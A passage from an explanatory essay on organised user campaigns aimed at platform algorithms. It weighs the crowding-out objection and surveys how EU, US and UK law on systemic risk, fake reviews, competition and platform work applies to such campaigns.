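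Organised groups may also crowd out unorganised ones. Suppose 1,000 equally good songs, each by a different unknown artist, compete for 100 recommendations on a music service, so each has a 10% chance. If the fans of 50 artists organise and secure places for all of them, the other 950 songs compete for the remaining 50 places and their chance falls to about 5%. This hurts artists whose fans lack the time or contacts to organise, and the algorithm may already have neglected those artists. If every artist's fans organised equally well, the chances would return to 10% and the effort would be wasted.

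This objection is strongest when places are scarce and the group wants more than an accurately informed platform would give it. It is weaker against the users who correct the tags on their photos, because the photos then appear only in searches where they already belonged.

### What the law requires

The main laws in this area do not require a group guarantee. They deal with deception, systemic risks and workers' rights instead.

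The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring robustness. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. They must also analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation" affects those risks (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*). Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with measures that the European Commission's election guidelines (2024) describe as "reasonable, proportionate and effective". They must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights.

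Article 34 names two forms of manipulation, which fit a Sybil operator better than a collective. Because the article introduces them with the word "including", it could also cover real people who act together, but it doesn't specify how large a group a system must withstand.

The Commission has begun to enforce these duties. On 17 December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, it opened formal proceedings against TikTok. The announcement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, mentions the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of TikTok's recommender. The Commission suspected TikTok of failing to assess and reduce risks properly, so TikTok could be at fault even without proof that a group had changed its recommendations.

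US and UK rules on fake reviews focus on whether a review is genuine. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from buying reviews by people who never used the product, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Sites that merely host such reviews are largely exempt. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further. Since April 2025, it has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The UK's competition regulator, which had already been investigating under older consumer law, secured promises from Google and Amazon in 2025 to do more against fake reviews. Neither country's rules would obviously cover the *Helldivers 2* protest, because the protesters had played the game and were not known to have been paid.

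Competition law can treat workers as a cartel. In the EU, self-employed people generally count as businesses, so an agreement among them on a minimum price may be illegal price-fixing. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines exempt collective agreements on working conditions for self-employed people who work alone through labour platforms. An agreement negotiated with a delivery company fits this exemption more clearly than a campaign like #DeclineNow, which set its own minimum without negotiating. In the US, how far the labour exemption from antitrust law covers independent contractors is disputed. In 2022, a federal appeals court applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a pay dispute, even though they were contractors.

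The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) bans labour platforms from processing personal data to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as "collective bargaining and action", or to infer trade union membership. This limits some of the detection methods described earlier. For example, a delivery company that searched its records for drivers likely to join a campaign of refusals would probably break the ban. The ban appears to allow a robust design such as a pricing rule that reacts less to refusals, because the rule makes no prediction about anyone.

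The EU directive also lets workers ask for human review of significant automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. This would help drivers whom a detector wrongly flags. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reads the directive as recognising and promoting collective bargaining. The directive also presumes that workers are employees when a platform directs and controls their work. Employees can bargain together without breaking cartel rules, so drivers who gain that status would no longer need the exemption for the self-employed.

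Few of these protections are in force yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and until they do, workers generally can't rely on it against a private company. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The Commission can take the other governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.
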